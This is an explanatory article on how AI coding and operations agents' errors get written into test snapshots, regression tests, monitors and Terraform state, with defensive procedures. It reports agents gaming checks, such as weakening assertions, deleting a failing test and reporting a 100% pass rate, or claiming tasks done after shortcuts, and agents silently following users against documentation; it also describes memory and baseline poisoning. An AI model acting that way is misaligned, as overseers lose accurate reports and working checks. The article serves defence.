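# How an agent's mistakes become the baseline for later checks, and how to prevent it

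## What a baseline is and how an error gets into one

A baseline is a recorded output, setting, range or label that a later check compares against. Much automated checking works this way. A regression test runs a program after a change and compares its behaviour with its earlier behaviour. A configuration tool compares a running server's settings with those on file. An anomaly monitor compares today's traffic with a range computed from past traffic. Any difference from the baseline is called drift, whether harmful or intended. These checks save work because nobody has to determine the right answer again for each run. But they only show whether a system still matches the record, and the record can be wrong.

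An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, changing settings or assigning labels, can introduce an error into a baseline. Suppose an online shop's policy is to refund 90% of the price of opened goods. The owner asks an agent to tidy up the refund code, and the agent sets the rate to 80% by mistake. It then writes a test by running the new code on a $100 order and saving the result, $80, as the expected value, so the test passes. A developer merges the changes, which also put 80% into the configuration file. Over the next few weeks, a monitor of average refunds settles at around $80 per $100 order.

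The ground truth, meaning what is in fact correct, is still $90. Acceptance is the step at which a person or an automatic process writes an output into the baseline, and here it was the merge. From then on the shop has a contaminated baseline, one containing an error that checks treat as correct. When a customer complains and a second developer restores the 90% rate, the test fails, the configuration tool reports drift and the monitor sends an alert. The refund policy would show her that 90% is correct, but if she trusts the three alarms instead of looking it up, she will change the rate back to 80%.

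### The comparison

Write x for the value a check observes, b for the baseline and τ for the tolerance. The check raises an alarm when

|x − b| > τ

For text or files, |x − b| is a count of differences, and τ is zero if the match must be exact. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, describes security products that use the same scheme. They watch a network for days or weeks to build a profile of normal activity, then compare current activity with thresholds related to that profile. If web traffic usually takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the network's edge during working hours, a much larger share triggers an alert.

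Let t be the ground truth and e the error in the baseline, so b = t + e. If the system repeats the error, x equals b, the distance is zero, and the check passes. If someone corrects the system, x equals t, the distance is |e|, and the check raises an alarm if |e| exceeds τ. With a tolerance of $2, the shop's test passes a refund of $80 and rejects one of $90.

A pass is therefore rather weak evidence about the true error. A passing value can be as far as τ + |e| from the truth, because |x − t| ≤ |x − b| + |b − t|, and the check does not measure e. Reducing τ does not change e, and it makes the check more likely to reject a correction, because a smaller baseline error is then enough to cause a failure.

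*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often this happens with generated tests. The researchers took 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from three open-source Python libraries, injected small artificial faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write regression tests for the faulty code. They then ran every test on both the faulty version and the correct one.

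| On faulty code | On correct code | Their name for the test | Share, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | fault-enforcing | 8.4–16.9% |
| fails | passes | fault-revealing | 2.4–4.8% |
| passes | passes | weak | 41.4–69.5% |
| fails | fails | invalid | 15.9–37.0% |

A fault-enforcing test is a contaminated baseline, and every project had 3.5 to 6.5 times as many of these tests as tests that revealed the fault. The percentages apply to tests generated for code that already contained a fault, so the share among all generated tests in an ordinary project would be lower. The study also used artificial faults, a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), and a simulated developer that accepted tests without looking at them.

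An alarm on the correct value does more damage when software responds to it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which an optimizer program kept rewriting the reviewing agent's instructions to raise its score. A data-loading bug had flipped some of the human reviewers' labels from "violation" to "no violation". When the agent correctly flagged an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses, the scoring counted this as a false positive, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. No agent's mistake caused the wrong labels, so the case illustrates only what happens once a baseline is wrong, but the comparison works the same way whatever the source of the error. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which concerns agents that rebuild applications from recorded references, gives a smaller example. A generated test typed into a page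 before the page was ready and lost the input, and an agent that builds faithfully to such a reference reproduces the measurement error.

### Three conditions

An agent's mistake becomes a baseline problem when the agent's output can enter the baseline, is accepted without being tested against independent evidence, and is reused in later checks. If any of these conditions is missing, it is an ordinary mistake.

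Agents now routinely change the baseline, at least in software. Milanese (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories and found that those involving a coding agent added tests more often than human-only ones (odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.58), but modified and deleted existing tests less often. So agents mostly add to the baseline, but they can also weaken what is already there. In the case study *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent assigned to fix failing tests replaced a strict equality check with a condition that almost anything would satisfy. In another instance, it removed a test case that kept failing, and its final report showed a 100% pass rate. An agent can also change a baseline indirectly. The shop's agent never touched the refund monitor, but the monitor computed its range from the agent's refunds.

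Evidence counts as independent if it would have come out differently had the agent been wrong. The refund policy is independent evidence, but running the agent's code and comparing the result with the code's own output is not. Yet tools that generate regression tests usually rely on that comparison, keeping a test only if it passes on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that if the code is faulty, a test that would reveal the fault fails, so the tool repairs or discards it, and every test the tool keeps either misses the fault or enforces it. They found fault-revealing tests only because they kept the failing tests that existing tools discard. A human approver adds independent evidence only by consulting something other than the output, since the output and its test will always agree.

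A bad entry persists when it is reused. Charoosaei and colleagues followed their fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, and 83–91% still enforced the fault at the end. Agents also do not reliably notice errors in the earlier work they build on. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software over several stages, reports that in 94.9% of cases after a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

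An agent's memory of past work resembles a baseline because later steps rely on it, and an experiment on agents' memory suggests why errors in such records are hard to spot. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in agents' memory, and the agents quoted the distorted record in 97% of the resulting wrong answers. The experiment then asked the model to diagnose these failures. Without being told the outcomes, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. When told the outcomes, it mostly attributed the failures to the step that composed the answer, because the record appeared to support the answer.

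### Why more checks do not help

When checks are unreliable, the natural response is to add more. This works well if the checks fail independently. If three such checks each miss 20% of errors, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Three checks that share a wrong baseline all miss the same error every time. The shop's test, configuration file and monitor all took the $80 figure from one agent's output, so they are effectively one baseline, and each check compares $80 with $80. When somebody corrects the figure, all three raise alarms together, which people can easily mistake for independent evidence that the correction is wrong.

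Real systems sit between the two cases. Suppose a fraction q of an agent's errors gets into the shared baseline, and each of k checks independently misses a fraction m of the rest. The overall miss rate is

q + (1 − q) × m^k

With q at 5% and m at 20%, three checks miss 5.76% of errors and ten miss 5.00001%. The rate never falls below q, however many checks are added. Adding a single check that works from the written policy to the first three lowers the rate from 5.76% to about 1.2%, even if it also misses 20% of errors, provided its misses are unrelated to those of the first three.

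An example from outside AI is the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, which went into orbit in 1990 with the wrong curve, an error ten times the specified tolerance. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the error to a lens that was 1.3 mm out of place in the optical device that the contractor, Perkin-Elmer, used as a template for the mirror's shape. Perkin-Elmer relied on the same device to guide the polishing and to verify the finished surface, so the mirror closely matched the faulty reference. The final test data "appeared 'perfect'", according to Rodney's *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*.

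Two other optical instruments independently showed the error during manufacture, but people at the time discounted both as flawed. Rodney reports that consultants concluded a proper cross-check would have revealed discrepancies too large to ignore. A second reference therefore helps only if somebody treats a disagreement as possible evidence against the baseline. At Perkin-Elmer, which was under heavy cost and schedule pressure, nobody with the expertise did this in enough detail.

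### Missed bugs, poisoning and legitimate change

An ordinary missed bug doesn't leave behind a test that fails when someone later fixes it. If the shop had never tested refunds, or had only tested that some refund went out, the 80% rate would have gone unnoticed and the later fix would not have failed any test. A test that only checks for some refund is one of the weak tests in the table above, which are the largest group in all three projects. Weak tests are wasteful and give false comfort.

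Poisoning differs from an honest error because somebody wants the false entry there. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes an attacker who begins with a little malicious activity and increases it so slowly that a continuously updated profile absorbs it as normal. Defences against poisoning focus on who is writing. For example, one category of failure in *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, is untrusted memory overriding a stronger source, whether or not the content is accurate. Access controls that keep intruders out won't stop an honest error, because its source is allowed to write.

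The two can also combine. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted false records in a store, then let an agent answer questions from it and write its answers back. The agent wrote all the later false records itself, by mistake. Runs tended to end with the store either mostly clean or almost wholly false, depending largely on how readily the model copied the records it retrieved. The tests were synthetic and do not show how common this is in deployed systems. The process can also start without an attacker. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that distil rules from their own past tasks. They found correlations between older and newer rules that are consistent with errors reproducing themselves but do not prove it.

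Legitimate change is the hardest of the three to tell apart, because it raises the same alarm as the correction of an agent's error. Suppose the shop's baseline is a correct $90 and the owner raises the rate to 95%. The new refund of $95 is right, but the check raises an alarm because the baseline is now wrong. The values of x, b and τ aren't enough to distinguish the two situations; that requires knowing whether b was true when somebody accepted it.

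Baselines go stale and need to be replaced. NIST warns that a fixed profile will eventually become inaccurate and needs regenerating from time to time, and the US federal security control in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-2* requires new baselines as systems change. The easy way to refresh a baseline is to record whatever the system does now, but this accepts the current behavior as correct, so an error can get in just as it could the first time. An agent with permission to re-record the expected value whenever a test fails can record any of its own mistakes as the new expected value.

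### Questions to ask of any baseline

A list of who can write to a baseline should include indirect writers, such as any program whose behaviour helps set a monitor's normal range, and any agent that is allowed to edit, loosen or delete entries as well as add them.

NIST's glossary defines a *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that can change only through change control. This is a sound rule for who may write to a baseline, but it doesn't ensure that an entry is right, since a committee can formally agree on a wrong value such as $80. Accepting an entry should also require a policy, a specification or a measurement that supports it and did not come from the system under test.

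The harm a wrong baseline does depends on what relies on it. If only one test uses it, the error does little harm. If a monitor, a deployment gate and an optimizer that rewrites an agent's instructions also use it, all their results since the baseline was accepted are in doubt, and people may have undone good work because one of them raised a false alarm.

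## Recording expected results for software tests

A software test has two parts. The first sets up a situation and runs the program, for example by requesting a refund on a $100 order. The second, the test oracle, provides the correct result for comparison. Working out the correct result is often harder than running the program, and software engineers call this the test oracle problem.

Someone can work out the correct result for a test from the requirements, which takes time, or derive it from a formal specification, which somebody has to write first. It is easier to run the program once and store whatever it returns. *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (Molinelli, Di Grazia et al., 2025) points out that popular test generators rely on stored results and general rules, so they miss failures that depend on what the program is for, such as a wrong refund of $80 that looks normal to anyone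 who doesn't know the shop's policy.

Language models offer another option, because they can often guess a function's purpose from its name and context. Molinelli and colleagues tried this on 13,866 oracles from 135 Java projects, all newer than the models' training data. The models' oracles had a mutation score (the share of small artificial faults that the tests detect) comparable to that of human-written ones.

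A mutation score measures how many changes to the current program the tests detect. If that program is wrong, a test that expects the wrong result can still catch mutants and raise the score. For example, the shop's $80 test would fail if a mutant changed the refund rate to zero, and that failure would count toward the score.

### How snapshot testing works

Snapshot testing is the simplest way of using a program's own output as the expected result. Web developers use it mainly for user interfaces, where writing out hundreds of lines of expected page code by hand would be tedious. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, describe how it works in Jest, a JavaScript testing framework with over 30 million downloads a week:

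1. A developer writes a test that runs some code and ends with a command to match a snapshot. The developer doesn't supply an expected value.
2. On the first run, Jest stores the output in a file. It has nothing to compare the output with, so it verifies nothing.
3. On later runs, Jest compares the new output with the stored one, and the test passes if they are identical.
4. If they differ, the test fails and Jest displays the differences. The developer then either fixes the code or, if the change was intentional, tells Jest to overwrite the snapshot.

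The current output therefore becomes the baseline on the first run and again at every update. This also happens if someone deletes the stored file, because Jest treats the next run as a first run. An agent that deletes a snapshot to get rid of a failure makes the test pass by replacing the baseline with the current output.

Snapshots are nevertheless good at detecting unintended changes. Fujita and colleagues searched 13,256 popular JavaScript repositories and found 340 that used Jest snapshots. They could run the tests in 249 of these and mutation testing in only 51. In those 51, the median mutation score was 28.8% without the snapshot tests and 36.5% with them. The two types of test caught largely different mutants. At the median, snapshots alone caught 9.5% of mutants, other tests alone caught 9.9%, and both types caught 12.4%.

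One developer the researchers surveyed explained why this happens. A developer who changes one input usually tests the output that should change with it, while a snapshot also shows changes in other outputs. Another developer relied on snapshots to catch unexpected output after upgrading outside libraries. The mutation experiment could only measure how well snapshots detect changes. Its tool requires every test to pass before it inserts any faults, so a snapshot that recorded a bug would have counted as correct.

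Snapshot tests are weakest when developers update the snapshots. Of the 60 experienced developers who gave usable answers, 17 (28.3%) said snapshot results are hard to review or interpret, the most common complaint. Thirteen complained of false alarms, for example when renaming one style class breaks every related snapshot. Ten said it is easy to overlook a problem and update a snapshot by accident, and ten listed easy updating as an advantage. Only about 5% of the developers invited took part, so these figures are rough.

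Frequent false alarms get people used to updating snapshots, and a long list of differences can hide the one line that matters. One developer wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". An agent told to make all the tests pass can do so by running the same update command.

### Tests that models write from faulty code

A snapshot tool records a program's mistakes as expected results when it runs the program, and a language model can do the same just by reading the code. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) give the example of a function they wrote, find_sum, which should add two numbers but also adds 1. The tests that GitHub Copilot generated for it expected 1 plus 2 to equal 4, and 0 plus 0 to equal 1.

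Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens with real bugs. They took 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) affected by 233 bugs in 17 open-source Java projects. For each method they had the buggy version and the version that developers later fixed. They asked 11 models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, to write tests from the buggy version and separately from the fixed one. They then ran every test on both versions and classified it by the results:

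- A misguided test passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code.
- An effective test fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code.
- A true negative passes on both, usually because it doesn't touch the bug.
- A false positive fails on both, because it expects something that neither version does.

Charoosaei and colleagues sorted tests the same way in their study of artificial faults, and their fault-enforcing tests correspond to the misguided tests here.

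One of the bugs was in StringUtils.equals, a method that compares the contents of two pieces of text. Java can hold the text "abc" in several types of object, including a String and a StringBuilder, and the method should treat them as equal. The buggy version calls String's own comparison, which returns false unless the other object is also a String. A model given this code treated the behaviour as intended and wrote a test requiring the method to return false for a String and a StringBuilder with the same text. Fixing the method later would make that test fail.

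Buggy code led models to write more misguided tests, which protect the bug, and fewer effective tests, which expose it. On average, 3.84% of the tests written from buggy code were misguided, compared with 0.46% of those written from fixed code. The share of effective tests was 2.98% from buggy code and 8.51% from fixed code.

These percentages are small partly because most tests never touch the bug. Counting methods instead of tests gives a better idea of the damage. On average, 62 of the 318 buggy methods received at least one misguided test, and 45 received at least one effective test. If developers had accepted every passing test, about one in five buggy methods would have ended up with a contaminated baseline.

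Many test generators worsen the problem by keeping only the tests that pass, which removes every test that exposes a bug. Mathews and Nagappan compared three tools on 287 faulty student programs. Copilot, which didn't filter its tests, produced a suite that passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct solution in 12 cases (4.2%). CoverAgent, which discards failing tests, did so in 171 cases (59.6%). CoverUp, which tries to repair failing tests, produced only 91 suites, and 62 of these (68.1%) did the same.

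The researchers also tried the two filtering tools on a real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which had used the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for over three years. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

### Why better test writers were misled more

Zhao and colleagues found that models that wrote a larger number of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write more misguided tests from buggy code (r = 0.90). This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the percentages of effective and misguided tests were also strongly correlated (r = 0.72). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate on both measures, with 10.77% effective tests from fixed code and 5.27% misguided tests from buggy code.

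This is probably because both results depend on the same skill. To write a test from code, a model has to work out what the code returns for some input. When the buggy and fixed versions return different outputs for that input, a model that traces the code accurately will record the right output if it sees the fixed version, which makes an effective test. If it sees the buggy version, it will record the wrong output, which makes a misguided test. A weaker model more often predicts an output that neither version returns.

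The researchers also looked for this effect in the probabilities that models assign to text. They gave three open models a test T, made up of tokens (word fragments) t₁ to tₙ, together with a piece of code C, and calculated the score

S(T, C) = (1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The score is the average log probability a model assigns to each token of a test, given the code and the tokens before it, so a higher score means the model treats the test as more likely. With DeepSeek-V3, misguided tests scored −1.21 beside the buggy code and −1.31 beside the fixed code, so each token was on average about 10% more probable beside the buggy code. Effective tests showed the opposite pattern, scoring −1.30 beside the buggy code and −1.23 beside the fixed code. The other two models gave similar results for both kinds of test. The code in the prompt therefore changes which expected results a model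 treats as likely, even when another model wrote the test.

### Replacing the code with a description

If the code misleads the model, one remedy is to withhold it when asking for tests. Zhao and colleagues first had a model read the buggy method and write a short description of what the method is meant to do. They then removed the method's code and asked for tests based on the description. The table shows the results for this approach and several alternatives, averaged over all the models.

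| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for faults first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after looking for faults | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |

Adding the description beside the code made almost no difference, and neither did asking the model to look for faults while the code was still in view. The model probably follows the code because it gives an exact answer for every input, while a description is more general. Removing the code without replacing it reduced misguided tests, but the model then had to guess, and only 57% of its tests passed on either version, compared with 81% for tests written from the description.

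A description derived from buggy code can still be right, because descriptions usually leave out the details, and the bug is often in the details. For example, "Compares the contents of two texts" correctly describes StringUtils.equals even though the code is wrong. The researchers checked 318 descriptions from each of two models, which were told to look for faults when writing them. About 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's preserved the bug, while 62% and 47% stated the correct behaviour. The rest did neither. For Gemini, half of the methods whose description preserved the bug received a misguided test, compared with 7% of the others.

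A model told to look for faults can also invent them, and the share of tests that failed on both versions rose slightly, from about 16% to 18%. On code without bugs, the basic form of the method produced about as many false alarms as writing tests from the code did, so developers could use it without knowing in advance whether a bug exists.

The method works when a model can guess the intention from general knowledge. Most programmers would agree on what a method called "equals" should do, but the word "refund" doesn't suggest returning 90% of the price. A model that read the shop's code would probably describe it as refunding 80%, and the tests would repeat the error. The researchers similarly warn that a model may not know enough about a specialised system to infer what its code is for. A description derived from the code is also not independent evidence, as defined in the previous section,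 and the shop would still need its written policy.

### Results with newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or slightly earlier. More recent studies use stronger models but mostly ask different questions.

*TestEvo-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents keep tests up to date as code changes. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in 77.5% of cases when writing new tests, and in about 74.5% when updating existing ones. A test counted as a success if it passed on the new code and failed on the old code. This rule works only if the new code is right. If an agent had just changed the refund rate from 90% to 80% by mistake, a test expecting an $80 refund on a $100 purchase would meet both conditions. The results show that agents can make tests match the code, which is harmful when the code is wrong.

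*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that model-written tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests detected five. The study covers cases where a developer fixes a bug and needs a test to stop it from coming back. By then someone already knows the old behaviour was wrong, so the result doesn't show that a model would have found the bug unaided.

Even knowing that a program has a bug is not always enough to write a test that exposes it, because the model also has to work out what the program should have done. *VIBEPASS* (2026) told 12 models that a program contained a bug and asked for a test that would expose it. On average, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the same model had already recognized that the program was buggy without being told, and 33.6% of the time when it hadn't.

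The most direct evidence on current agents comes from *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026). It tested 14 agent configurations in small repositories where a tempting shortcut would make the job look finished. In some tasks, a test and the code disagreed, and the agent had to find out which was wrong. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice.

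The agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. In six replies each, Claude Code, Opus 5 and Fable 5 never went along silently, while Codex always did. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies in one program and all six in another, so the software around a model affects this too. The samples are small, but they suggest that a developer who wrongly insists on $80 could get some agents to record it even when the correct policy is in the same folder.

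### When one agent writes both the fix and the test

Developers often ask an agent to fix a bug and add a test that shows the fix works. The usual check is that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Suppose the shop asks an agent to correct its $80 refunds, and the agent misreads the refund rate in the policy as 85%. It changes the code to match and writes a test that expects $85. The test meets both conditions, but the refund is still wrong.

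*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measured how often an agent's fix and test for the same bug are both wrong. An agent running GPT-5-mini wrote a fix and a test for each of 433 reported bugs in Python projects. The fix was wrong in 38.3% of cases and the test was wrong in 27.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 10.6% of cases (0.383 × 0.277), but both were wrong in 19.9%, 1.87 times as many. When the test was wrong, the fix was also wrong 71.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the agent misunderstanding the intended behaviour once and then building both the fix and the test on that misunderstanding.

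A test can also be correct but too weak. The study gives the example of a SymPy bug that left out brackets in printed fractions, which changed their mathematical meaning. A rigorous test checks the exact output and rejects a wrong fix. A lax test checks only that the output differs from the original buggy output, so it accepts the right fix but also a wrong one. A misaligned test records the wrong fix's output as the expected result, so it rejects the right fix and carries the mistake into later checks.

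The researchers gave tests of each type to an agent trying to fix the same bugs. Rigorous tests raised its success rate from 67.3% to 75.8%. Lax tests left it unchanged at 69.5%, and misaligned tests lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%. The starting rates differ because each type of test came from a different set of bugs.

The proposed remedy, CoHarden, has two stages. The agent first writes a test from the bug report, before it is allowed to change the program, so it cannot base the test on its own fix. It then writes a fix, generates plausible wrong variations of it, and tightens the test until few of those variations pass. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of correctly fixed bugs from 61.4% to 69.4%. The share was only 62.4% without the test-first stage and 61.0% without the tightening, so the method needs both stages. Stronger models also improved, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 70.8%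 to 78.7% and GPT-5.4 from 70.0% to 76.2%.

However, tightening lowered the share of tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the correct fix, from 83.3% at the start to 78.9% at the end. The researchers suspect that the shared error can return because the agent tightens the test to match what its current fix already does. Writing the test first reduces this risk, but the same agent can still misread the bug report before writing either the test or the fix.

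### How agents change existing tests

These experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often developers merge the results. The closest evidence comes from the merged pull requests that Milanese compared. For pull requests of the same size in a typical project, those involving an agent were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test than human-only ones. They were 5 to 8 points less likely to modify a test and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one.

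This is some reassurance that agents are not rewriting expected results on a large scale. Tests added with an agent's help also lacked an explicit check less often than those in human-only pull requests (6.4% compared with 10.6%). However, human developers more often put their checks in separate helper functions, which the study did not count.

Removing all the checks from an existing test was rare in both groups, at 0.79% of modified tests with agents and 0.49% without. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of those, agents did it far more often than people.

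But the study couldn't measure whether the expected results were right. If an agent changed $90 to $80 in an existing test, the test would still contain a check and would count as intact. The data also cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out changes that reviewers rejected. And since agents mostly add tests, their errors are more likely to enter the baseline as new expected results than as changes to old ones. A reviewer who looks only for suspicious edits to existing tests would miss errors in new ones.

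Leaving old tests unchanged can also be a mistake. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode on updating a project's tests after a change. As Milanese summarises the results, the agents could repair failing tests but did worst on stale tests, which still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents look for failures, so they can overlook stale tests.

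### Mocks

Tests often replace another component, such as a database or a payment service, with a simple stand-in called a mock. This makes the test faster and more predictable, but the mock is a stored assumption about how the other component behaves. Suppose the shop's refund code sends amounts in dollars, and the test uses a mock payment service that accepts dollars. If the real service expects cents, the test will pass, but customers will receive a hundredth of their money. Hora and Robbes (2026) note in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that such a test is only reliable if the mock matches the real component, and that the mock can stop matching as the real code changes.

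Hora and Robbes examined over 1.2 million commits (saved changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Milanese compared Java tests within the same projects and found no clear difference, though the estimate was imprecise. The gap Hora and Robbes found may therefore partly reflect which projects use agents.

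Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocks in the instruction files that agents read at the start of a session. A team can also occasionally run the most important tests against the real component, which would reveal an outdated mock.

### Accepting a new or changed expected result

The following procedure is for storing a new expected result or changing an existing one, whether a person or an agent does it. It is worth the effort for results that affect money, permissions or stored data. For page layout, checking the differences carefully is usually enough.

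1. Find a source for the expected result before running the code. For the refund, the source is the written policy, and 90% of $100 is $90. If the only source is the program's own output, the result can still be useful for noticing changes, but mark it as unconfirmed.
2. If an agent is writing the code too, have it write the test first, or give the requirement to a separate session that can't see the code. Check the number against the source in either case, because two sessions can misread a policy in the same way.
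3. Run the test. If it fails, keep it until someone has compared both the code and the expected result with the source. Do not let a tool repair or discard it automatically.
4. If the test is for a bug fix, make sure that it fails on the old code, then try some plausible wrong fixes. A good refund test rejects $85 as well as $80.
5. If an existing result has changed, match each difference to a change that somebody asked for, and update only those entries. If there are too many differences to read, split the snapshot into smaller ones instead of approving it whole.
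6. Look for checks that have disappeared, such as deleted snapshot files or tests that no longer compare anything, and for new mocks. Set the automated build to fail when a snapshot is missing, so that it can't quietly store a new one.
7. Write the source next to the expected result, along with the name of the person who checked it. A developer who restores the 90% rate and sees the $80 test fail can then look up the policy, or see that nobody ever confirmed the $80.

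## Deciding whether to revert or adopt a configuration change

When a snapshot test fails, a developer can fix the code or overwrite the snapshot. Server administrators face a similar choice when a setting no longer matches its baseline, but their tools can also change the running system to match the baseline. If a mistake gets into the baseline, the tool may flag a later correction and also undo it.

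Companies rent servers, databases and firewalls from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Many engineers write the settings for these resources in code files and use a tool to create whatever the files specify. This practice is called infrastructure as code. The most popular tool is HashiCorp's Terraform, which had 62% of the market in 2025, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

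### Desired, recorded and live state

Terraform works with three versions of the same system:

- The desired state is the configuration code, which lists what the engineers want to exist.
- The recorded state is a state file, which lists the resources Terraform manages and their settings when it last saved them. As HashiCorp's *State* explains, the file's main purpose is to link each item in the code to a real object, so that Terraform knows which running server is "the web server".
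- The live state is what is actually running. Terraform finds it by asking the cloud provider about each resource in turn.

An engineer normally runs `terraform plan` to preview changes and then `terraform apply` to make them. Adding the option `-refresh-only` to either command brings the state file up to date without changing the live system.

| Command | What it compares | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
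| plan | the code with the live resources listed in the state file | nothing |
| apply | the same | the live resources, then the state file |
| plan, refresh-only | the state file with the live resources | nothing |
| apply, refresh-only | the same | the state file |

An ordinary plan also checks the live resources before proposing changes, but it keeps the results in memory. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* notes that the state file changes only when someone completes an apply.

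An ordinary plan uses the code as its baseline and a refresh-only plan uses the state file, so one can show a difference when the other shows none.

Terraform can also miss differences. It doesn't look for resources that are missing from its state file, so if somebody creates a second server by hand, the server won't appear in any plan. Checking every live resource is slow in a large system, and HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* says that larger users often turn this check off. The plan then compares the code only with the state file, so it won't show a change to a live firewall.

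Engineers often have good reasons to change things outside Terraform. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider, who described urgent repairs, experiments with performance settings, and extra logging during debugging. Drift can also be unintentional. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on agents that detect drift, points out that a bug at the provider can create a resource with missing or wrong settings without any error being reported.

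### An agent opens a firewall port

Suppose Terraform manages the firewall in front of the online shop's web server. The Terraform code opens only port 443, which browsers use for secure pages. One night the warehouse stops receiving orders. An agent on call guesses that the firewall is blocking the warehouse's software and uses an AWS command to open port 8080 to every address on the internet. Ten minutes later, orders start arriving again.

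The warehouse's software had crashed and restarted, and it never used port 8080. The port should be closed, but the timing makes it look as if the agent fixed the problem by opening it. The team can revert the change, adopt it into the code, or hold it for review.

| Situation | Code | State file | Live firewall | Next ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 443 | 443 | 443 | no changes |
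| After the agent's change | 443 | 443 | 443, 8080 | close 8080 |
| Team reverts | 443 | 443 | 443 | no changes |
| Team adopts | 443, 8080 | 443, 8080 | 443, 8080 | no changes |
| Team holds | 443 | 443 | 443, 8080 | close 8080 |
| Team only runs a refresh-only apply | 443 | 443, 8080 | 443, 8080 | close 8080 |

The team can revert the change by running an ordinary apply, which closes port 8080, or adopt it by adding the port to the code and updating the state file. Later plans will show no changes in either case, so they can't be used to tell which decision the team made or whether it was right.

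Adopting the change here makes the mistake part of the baseline. If a security engineer later notices the open port and closes it by hand, the next Terraform plan will include reopening it. If the company runs applies automatically, Terraform will then reopen the port. To correct the mistake permanently, she has to remove the port from the code before applying.

Holding the change keeps the difference visible, but any routine apply will close the port, even one meant only to update an unrelated setting. Closing it would be harmless in this example, but could cause an outage if the warehouse did need the port. The team therefore has to stop applies to the firewall until it decides.

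A refresh-only apply, the last row of the table, is easy to mistake for a decision. It records the open port in the state file, so later refresh-only plans show no drift. Some editions of HashiCorp's hosted service run refresh-only checks periodically and display an alert when they find drift. A refresh-only apply would stop that alert, even though nobody has approved the port and an ordinary plan would still propose closing it.

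### Reading the differences

A plan may also show too little for a reviewer to decide. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, the reader opens port 8080 too, but by creating a new security group (a set of firewall rules) and attaching it to a server in place of the old one. The refresh-only plan then shows that one group's ID has replaced another's. Because the new group isn't in the state file, the plan doesn't show that it opens port 8080 to the whole internet, and a reviewer has to look up the ID to find out.

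Replacing the group also removed the rule that let engineers log in to the server remotely. The tutorial fixes this by adding the new group to the code and keeping the old one, so the next apply restores remote login. This adopts the addition of the new group and reverts the removal of the old one. Copying the live settings exactly into the code would have made the loss of remote access part of the baseline.

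Suri (2026), in *Event-Driven IaC Operations with Azure SRE Agent*, gives an example where one incident calls for three different decisions. In this demonstration of a Microsoft product, an engineer responds to a slow web application by making three changes outside Terraform. An agent then investigates the drift and recommends what to do about each one:

| Change | Effect | Agent's recommendation |
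|---|---|---|
| Extra labels on the resources | none | revert at any time |
| Minimum version of TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, lowered from 1.2 to 1.0 | weaker security | revert immediately |
| Larger server | cost rises from about $13 to $73 a month | do not revert until someone fixes the slow code |

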